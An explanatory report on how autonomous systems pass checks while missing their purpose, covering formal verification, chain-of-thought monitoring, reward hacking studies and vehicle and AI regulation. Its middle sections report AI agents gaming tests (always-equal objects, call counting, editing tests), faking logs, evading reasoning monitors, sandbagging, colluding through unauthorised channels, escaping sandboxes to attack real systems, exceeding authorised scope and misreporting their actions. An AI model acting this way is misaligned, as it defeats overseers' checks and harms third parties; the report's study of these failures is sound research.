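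Simulated flights had missed this fault because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel. The simulator was more useful for the rule against flying within 500 feet of anyone, but to check that rule properly, the researchers needed a model that included distances. They wrote one in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft, the agent orders avoidance, and the aircraft turns right and later turns back. They varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the checker confirmed the rule every time.

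They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulation of the same encounter. At the longest sensor range, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator. The most likely reason was that the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second. With that turn rate added, the model gave 929 feet and the rule still held. The margin above the limit was 629 feet in the first proof but only 320 feet in the simulator.

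A more detailed model is not always better, because it may cover fewer situations. If the model contains only a yes-or-no alert, the checker can try every pattern of alerts. Adding positions and speeds lets the checker test distances, but only for the encounters somebody has set up. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes similar work on a robot that hands table legs to a person. Formal checks, simulations and physical trials each helped correct the models or requirements used in the others.

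### Good intentions and false beliefs

Suppose the aircraft's sensor fails to detect a glider. The agent forms no belief about an intruder, so the aircraft flies straight on and collides with the glider. The formula for head-on encounters still holds because it begins with "if the agent believes". The formula for the 500-foot rule also holds because it states that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. An aircraft with no working sensors would satisfy this second formula on every flight. The proof was sound for the model, where the belief always matched the true distance. Webster and colleagues state that they assumed accurate sensors.

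Fisher and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that no model of the real world is perfect, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. They also want to distinguish an agent that knowingly chooses something dangerous from one that does so unknowingly. In their rescue example, a robot leaves a collapsed building only when it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If it leaves while someone lies undetected under the rubble, it has still made the best decision its information allowed. People often judge each other this way. The captains at Warsaw, for example, wanted to stop the aircraft but were mistaken about which wheels had touched down.

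Distinguishing a false belief from a bad goal helps whoever has to prevent the next accident, since a false belief calls for better sensors and a bad goal calls for a different program. The distinction is much less useful to the person trapped under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues therefore separate checking that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from checking that those beliefs are accurate, and they deal only with the first. Their method can narrow the requirement gap, because people can compare readable goals with the purpose, but it leaves the model gap largely unchanged. The fuel fault is a partial exception, because the false belief there would have come from the agent's own record-keeping.

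Checking an agent's reasons does not close even the requirement gap, because the agent avoids only what somebody has defined as bad. Webster and colleagues warn against taking the requirements or their translation into logic for granted. The central formula also does not cover uncertain outcomes, yet a driver rarely believes that overtaking *will* cause a crash, only that it might. Fisher and colleagues leave probabilities to future work, along with agents that learn or make new plans for themselves.

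### Systems without a readable goal

A neural network has no list of goals to inspect. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a trade-off between explicit agents, which are often easier to understand and verify, and learned systems, which usually cope better with large problems. Machine learning was not central in eight of the 11 case studies its participants discussed. A system can also combine the two, with a learned component interpreting the surroundings and an explicit program making the decisions. An underwater vehicle in the report uses neural networks to read sonar images and a separate structure to manage its plan. People can still read the plan, but it depends on beliefs that come from a neural network.

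AI agents built on language models usually leave the decisions to the learned part as well. However, many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering or acting, and this "chain of thought" looks like a BDI agent's reasons. A reader may find a goal stated there in plain English. But a BDI agent is built so that its plan produces its behaviour, while a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what it does next.

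To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers plant a hint to the answer in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Models trained to reason are still more faithful than models that are not. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar evidence from Anthropic's study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. In some cases, the model wrote a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, but had reached the answer through a different computation.

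Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated when a model settles on its answer. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and multiple-choice questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A small trained program, called a probe, read the model's internal activity.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer.
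- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the first two methods often detected the model's answer long before it appeared in the text. The model kept writing what looked like deliberation after its answer was settled. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy, but by only 30% on hard science questions.

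The researchers also compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text went on, using a measure on which zero means they improved together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones, so on hard questions its text kept pace with its internal state. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Reversals in a model's reasoning appeared almost only in answers where the probe also showed large shifts, which suggests that the reversals expressed real uncertainty.

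The more a task requires written reasoning, then, the more that reasoning tends to reveal. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two further studies from 2025 that reached the same conclusion. This is fairly encouraging for safety, since a long and complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing any of it down. But a multiple-choice answer is much simpler to look for than an aim. An agent could write out honest reasoning for a hard task without ever mentioning what it was trying to achieve.

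*Lie to Me* (2026) calls reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect what matters. Reasoning that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

A stated reason can at least be tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning. Suppose an agent refuses a refund because, according to its reasoning, the receipt is missing. The tester submits the same request with a receipt. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was not the whole reason. If it grants the refund, the explanation has passed one test, but that checks far less than a model checker does by searching through every choice.

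### GPT-6 Astra

Written reasoning may also become less informative from one model to the next. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a July 2025 paper that called monitoring reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect that it was deliberately underperforming or committing sabotage.

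Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show Astra's ability to do so, not its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the results on easy and hard questions. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

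The two findings are hard to interpret together because, to the extent that the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a less monitorable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, adding a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same update emphasises that OpenAI's measure of how often the model thinks about its own grading counts only the thoughts it writes down.

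An incriminating sentence in a model's reasoning is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but clean reasoning is weak evidence of a good aim, and weaker for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts worry more about the industry's direction, fearing that other companies will copy and extend an architecture used in Astra until models reason in ways that nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

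## AI agents that pass the check and miss the purpose

If developers can't rely on an AI agent's written reasoning to reveal its aim, they depend more on checking its results with tests, benchmarks and scores. But agents also use these checks to guide their work, and companies use them in training. Reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a measure through behaviour that defeats the measure's purpose, is a predictable result of using the same checks to shape agents and to evaluate them.

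### Why searching against a check finds its gaps

Krentsel and colleagues describe programming as a loop. The requirements R, the environment assumptions M and the check stay fixed, while the programmer keeps changing the program until the check accepts it. An AI agent can go round this loop far faster than any person, and it tends to find the gaps in the following way:

1. The agent writes a program and submits it.
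2. The check returns a score or some error messages, which reveal a little about what it rewards.
3. The agent keeps the changes that raise the score.
4. Any work that the purpose needs but the check doesn't measure costs time and earns nothing, so a program that skips this work scores higher.
5. The agent submits its highest-scoring program for acceptance by the same check, which it passes because the agent has fitted it to that check.

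Suppose, as an invented example, that one candidate program in a thousand passes the check but defeats the purpose, and that such programs are also the fastest. A programmer who writes a single program has a 0.1% chance of producing one of these, while an agent that tries 5,000 independent candidates has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. The agent will then choose it over every program that serves the purpose, because it is faster. A real agent also learns from failed candidates, so it should usually find such a program sooner.

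This process doesn't require the agent to deceive anyone. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects may tip the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again.

A check may also accept a bad program by accident. Programs use locks to stop two users from changing the same data at once. Krentsel and colleagues call it a false acceptance, but not reward hacking, if a programmer forgets a lock and the tests miss the mistake. If an agent removes the locks because the program then runs faster, and the tests never have two users writing at once, it is reward hacking, because the search for a higher score produced the fault.

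### A store that keeps nothing

An agent made a key-value store six times faster by writing a program that regenerated values instead of storing them. The program could pass the check only because no rule said that a store must keep what its users put in (a requirement gap) and because the benchmark used predictable values, whereas real users store arbitrary ones (a model gap).

If the developers fixed only the benchmark, by using unpredictable values, this program would fail. But the requirements would still not define what it means to keep a value. Krentsel and colleagues point out that "put and get values" doesn't cover crashes, so a program that held everything in temporary memory and lost it in a crash might pass.

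If the developers repaired only the requirements, the program would clearly violate them, but the benchmark would still accept it because the program would return the correct value in every test. Somebody might notice the trick by reading the code, but extra runs with predictable values would never expose it.

Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend repairing both. They also suggest releasing the new program to a few users first, perhaps with a monitor that compares the values the program returns with those originally written.

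A gap in the requirements can be enough to allow a hack, even when no assumption about the world is false. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that had to balance the work among the "experts" in an AI model, which are parts that each handle some of the inputs. It improved its score by sending no work to some experts, because the objective didn't require every expert to do something.

Having more AI agents review the result will catch ordinary mistakes, but the reviewers usually work from the same requirements, assumptions and tests as the agent that wrote the program. If the requirements don't include keeping data, all the reviewers may approve a data store that doesn't keep it.

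### Tests that contradict the task

It is hard to measure how often agents pass tests by cheating, because an ordinary benchmark counts a successful cheat as a success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It uses programming tasks from two established benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written task. In one task, a program has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the answer is 3. Another version of the benchmark keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one.

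The agents were told to follow the written task, so an ideal agent would pass none of the altered tests, and every pass counted as cheating. For the larger tasks, which involve several files of real software, altered tests were discarded if the known correct solution or the unchanged code could pass them. Each agent could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts.

GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 76% of the larger tasks when one test was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong test.

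The instructions forbade agents to change the tests, and some changed them anyway. Others found ways to cheat that respected the wording:

- returning an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeds
- counting how often the test had called the program, and giving a different answer the second time
- recognising the inputs used in the test and returning whatever answer it demanded.

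The requirement "Do not modify the tests" therefore also has a gap, because it rules out only one way of defeating the tests.

Zhong and colleagues then tried changing the conditions. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter instructions | Short | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Much stricter instructions | Short | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
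| Stricter instructions | Larger | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Larger | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | Larger | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | Larger | o3 | 49% | 12% |

GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the short tasks even when the instructions didn't mention passing all tests. The loosest instructions did ask agents to follow the specification "and pass all tests", and taking those words literally might explain some of the cheating. The strictest version told agents to stop if a test was wrong, explain why, and not shape the code to pass it. This nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on short tasks but made much less difference on larger ones.

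Letting agents call for a human reduced cheating more on the larger tasks. It gave them an acceptable way to fail, which suggests that much of the cheating by OpenAI's models came from lacking one. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Hiding the tests from the agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero. The runway network called for a similar precaution, since its developers were not allowed to see the images used to qualify it. But with the tests hidden, agents also did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks, though the tricks listed above still worked.

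Zhong and colleagues also asked language models to spot the cheating from records of the agents' actions. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks, where agents cheated more.

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. The study is more informative about what agents do when they can't, which matters because developers sometimes set impossible tasks without knowing it.

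### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, encounters reward hacking when it measures what they can do. Zhong and colleagues report that in 2025 METR caught models such as o3 tampering with the clock that timed their programs. A year later, models cheated so often that METR could not get a usable measurement.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited as cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

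The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Each method measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task that Sol completes by permitted means, but it may underrate the model, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with tasks it did not complete as intended. Leaving the cheating attempts out removes much of the evidence METR needed, because Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

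METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also cautions that a model's instructions and the software around it can affect how often it cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents in both studies cheated inside a test environment. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left theirs and broke into another company's systems.

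OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made it clear that agents should use only the specified weakness, and warned that any other approach would fail.

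Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%). METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it, so agents could have passed some of those tasks another way.

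OpenAI had intended the agents to work without access to the internet or, on these tasks, contact with each other. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

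The agents did not need to do any of this to score well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of METR's co-investigators, reports that within about four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so this would have been enough. But agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

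They therefore spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. In 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had successfully faked some of the output, though only in small and obvious trials. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Greenblatt found that the reason they most often gave for joining it was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for answers online more, but agrees that beliefs about the scorer kept many of them going long after they had the right flag.

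Krentsel and colleagues attribute the breach to both a model gap and a requirement gap. OpenAI wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated, which is clearly a model gap. They see a requirement gap because the task rewarded solutions without saying that agents had to find them inside the test environment. METR's account of the instructions makes this harder to accept, because it says the agent was told to use only one weakness in one program. That instruction ruled out searching another company's servers for help, but the scorer did not enforce it, which is closer to what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap.

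OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer because they believed it examined their methods. A stricter scorer that really did examine them would have given the agents no reason to stop.

Many of the agents also understood that they were doing something wrong. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". When the attack began, 533 agents were using the message system, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm real systems, then carried on when another agent sent "GO". A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

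Krentsel and colleagues describe a different kind of failure at Anthropic. In three of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the systems of real organisations through a wrongly configured test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they kept treating the real systems as part of the exercise despite evidence to the contrary. In the terms used for the rescue robot, this is mainly a false belief, and better information about the test environment might have stopped them. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, already had an accurate belief and acted against it.

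Training partly explains this behavior. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and for grading code, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is the loop described earlier, but it changed the agent as well as the program. OpenAI is now adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken.

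The agents also ran under unusual conditions, without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. When OpenAI later tested the research setting with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. METR's investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigators did not catch it lying about what it read, but they can't rule out that it did.

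The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents. In each case, an agent escaped a test environment, fabricated results or acted against what users wanted.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of how the model behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope.

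According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within permitted limits with pushing through obstacles.

An agent that gave up at every obstacle would never exceed its authority, but it would be of little use. Users want an agent to find another way when a file is missing or a program crashes, but not when somebody has withheld a permission on purpose. An agent that has only the text of its task may be unable to tell these obstacles apart, and a score based on finished tasks rewards it for getting past both.

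The evidence conflicts on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. OpenAI reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes did so even after the testers told it that any target not on their list was out of bounds.

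OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the institute notes that the model may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation. The figures also count completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to try. OpenAI's results cover a wider range of tasks. Astra may keep to its limits more often in general but do more damage when it exceeds them.

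### Would a better model infer the purpose?

These problems may fade as models come to understand people better. A human engineer knows without being told that a store must keep data, and a sufficiently capable model should know it too. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI reports progress from Sol to Astra.

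But across the models in the study, the more capable ones generally cheated more on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at finishing complex work but worse at respecting limits. In the institute's tests, according to Eastern Eye, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Along with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this is fairly strong evidence that a model can understand what people want and still not act on it. All these cases come from tests, many with safeguards removed, so they don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

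METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models show far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

Companies also try to write down the purposes that should guide a model in every task. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, for example, describe how each company wants its models to behave. These documents are still requirements rather than the purposes themselves, so even when carefully written they can leave things out, and their clauses can be ambiguous or conflict. An instruction to complete the user's task conflicts with an instruction to stay within the user's permission whenever the permission is too narrow for the task.

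Developers can search for such clauses by giving several models the same difficult case and checking where their answers differ, much as TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. The differences might come from the models' training rather than the text, so somebody still has to read the clause and decide. Agreement would not prove the clause was clear either, since all the models might misread it in the same way.

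A clearer document helps an agent that has misunderstood what people want, but it helps much less when the agent understands and does something else anyway. The ExploitGym instructions, for example, had very little effect on the agents that tried to fake their compliance. For those agents, developers have to change what training rewards or limit what the agent can do.

Even an agent that reliably acted on its understanding would sometimes need to ask. Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable agents to resolve common, well-documented gaps by themselves, leaving the rare ones and those that depend on a particular organisation. They imagine an agent that has learned how to delete files from a storage system. If the system later restores an old backup, the agent has to know whether the deleted files should come back. It cannot learn this from more examples of ordinary deletions, because one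 company may want its records to be recoverable and another may have promised a customer that the files were permanently deleted.

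## How laws and regulations state a purpose

A company can tell its own agent whether deleted files should be restored, but a cyclist can't instruct the driverless car in the next lane and depends on legislators and regulators to write its requirements. They too can leave part of their purpose out of what they write. Lawyers have studied this problem for decades, mostly as a choice between precise rules and open standards.

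### A pilot's sixtieth birthday

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver compares three ways of keeping unfit pilots out of airliners:

- Nobody may fly an airliner after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly an airliner if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly an airliner if they fall into certain categories, which long tables define by combinations of medical measurements.

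A clerk can apply the birthday rule in seconds, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets a 50-year-old with a weak heart keep flying. The second version states the purpose almost exactly, but two doctors may disagree about the same pilot. The tables match the purpose better than the birthday rule and leave less room for disagreement than the second version, but they are laborious to write and use. Diver wanted a rule to be clear, easy to apply and able to produce the behaviour its makers want, and he showed that improving one of these qualities often makes another worse.

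Julia Black's *Rules and Regulators* (1997) explains why precise rules miss their purpose. The rule-maker picks a feature, such as age, that usually accompanies the harm, but either can occur without the other. The designer who used a pair of switches to stand for "on the ground" had the same problem.

Many rules can be got round without being broken. *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), by Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, discusses companies that kept debts out of their accounts. British law required a group's accounts to include its subsidiaries, which it defined by share ownership and control of the board. A company could therefore set up a firm that it controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, and leave the loans there. The accounts followed the law but made the group look healthier to investors than it was. McBarnet and Whelan call this creative compliance,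 which means using the letter of a rule to defeat its spirit, and it is the same behaviour as reward hacking, carried out by lawyers and accountants.

An open standard, such as a duty to give a "true and fair view" of the finances, is harder to defeat in this way. But McBarnet and Whelan doubted that open standards would stay open, because companies press for guidance on what they mean, and the guidance can become new rules. Black later argued that regulation by broad principles depends on trust. Companies that expect a regulator to punish them with hindsight may do only what is clearly safe, and lose the freedom that the principles were meant to give them.

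Regulators can also specify the result they want and let companies choose how to achieve it, as they do with limits on car exhaust. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese, 2017) stresses that this approach works only if regulators can define and measure the result. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute far less during it than on the road. This was illegal because the law separately banned such devices. Without that ban, it would have been hard to show that a car that passed the test had broken the rules.

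### The EU AI Act: the provider declares a use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Many of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

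The legislators state what the law protects, including health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider states what the system is for. The provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design and test it. For the tests, the provider must choose measures and thresholds in advance that suit the intended purpose.

Suppose a provider declares that its tool ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble people the employer has hired before. The tool could do this very accurately and still overlook the best applicants. If the earlier recruits were mostly men, it might also rank women lower. The provider has to address this discrimination however it words the intended purpose, because discrimination threatens a fundamental right. Overlooking the best applicants is mainly a matter between the provider and its customer.

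A provider might try to reduce its duties by declaring a modest use, such as a tool that only "supports" recruiters who read every application. The Act limits this by requiring the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If busy recruiters can be expected to read only the top 50 applications, the provider has to plan for that. But "reasonably foreseeable" is open to interpretation, and the provider is the first to interpret it. An AI agent sold for general office work is even harder to fit into this scheme, because its users give it a new purpose with every task.

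These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate legislation and does not cover military systems.

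### The UK Automated Vehicles Act: a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 states its purpose in its text. Before a self-driving vehicle may use British roads, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether it can travel safely and legally, having particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would otherwise have.

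The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

The benchmark comes from the law on human drivers, where the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal test of whether a person is driving safely. The minister has to apply it to everything a vehicle might do in the future, whereas a court applies it to one piece of driving that has already happened, with witnesses and perhaps a video.

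The phrase has no agreed definition. The government asked for one in 2025 and mostly received lists of good driving habits, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. Members of the public who discussed the phrase in six workshops often found it somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which it compares with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

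The draft principles therefore describe how vehicles should behave. Among other things, they must follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the limits of their design. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. The existing figures also do not show how vehicles compare with careful and competent drivers. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. That suggests its cars are safer than average drivers, who include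 people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Vehicles can behave as required without achieving the purpose of the requirement. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will improve. This is an environment assumption, and whether it holds depends partly on how other road users react. One respondent warned that people might drive more aggressively around a car they found too cautious.

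The principles can also conflict, and the draft does not rank them. For example, the principles on hazards and traffic law can conflict when a car has to cross a solid white line to avoid a child. Because the draft includes the Highway Code, it also includes the Code's ambiguities, such as the instruction not to "cut in".

However, the draft is unusually explicit about bystanders. It states that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Without this principle, a fleet that saved many motorists but killed a few more cyclists could still meet the aim of making roads safer overall.

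### The UN regulation: the manufacturer makes the case

A similar benchmark now appears in international rules that the UN forum for harmonising vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first of the two instruments is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It is listed as number 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The second is a Global Technical Regulation with similar content, under a separate treaty that includes the United States.

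Sources differ on when the first instrument takes effect. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that it would enter into force about a month after the vote. A week before the vote, the British government said it expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because its treaty gives governments six months to object.

According to *Automated vehicles*, the regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The manufacturer must turn this into specific claims about its own vehicle and support them in a safety case, an assurance case about safety. It must also have a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. Alvarez (2026), in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, reports that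 independent auditors will examine this system. Manufacturers must also show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible, which directly addresses part of the model gap.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance figure. This makes creative compliance harder, because a manufacturer cannot build its car around a fixed test, as Volkswagen did.

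But it also gives the manufacturer a large part in deciding what "competent and careful" means. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car is safe around school buses, and cites 10,000 simulated encounters in which the car stopped within three seconds of the signal. The car that crept past the bus would pass all of them. An assessor would have to notice that the evidence doesn't support the claim. An audit of the safety management system might not help, since a company can have a sensible procedure for finding hazards and still miss this one.

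In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

### US Directive 3000.09: what the commander intends

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), comes closest to naming purpose in the sense used here. It covers both semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and attack targets without further human action. Both kinds must complete attacks within a time period, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or request input from its operator.

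The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A weapon can therefore work as its engineers specified and still cause an unintended engagement.

Engineers could prevent every unintended engagement by building a weapon that never fires. Unlike most requirements, the directive openly rules out its most obvious loophole. It defines minimising failures as making unintended engagements acceptably rare while still "meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

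The evidence includes tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter use. Some weapons need no such review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

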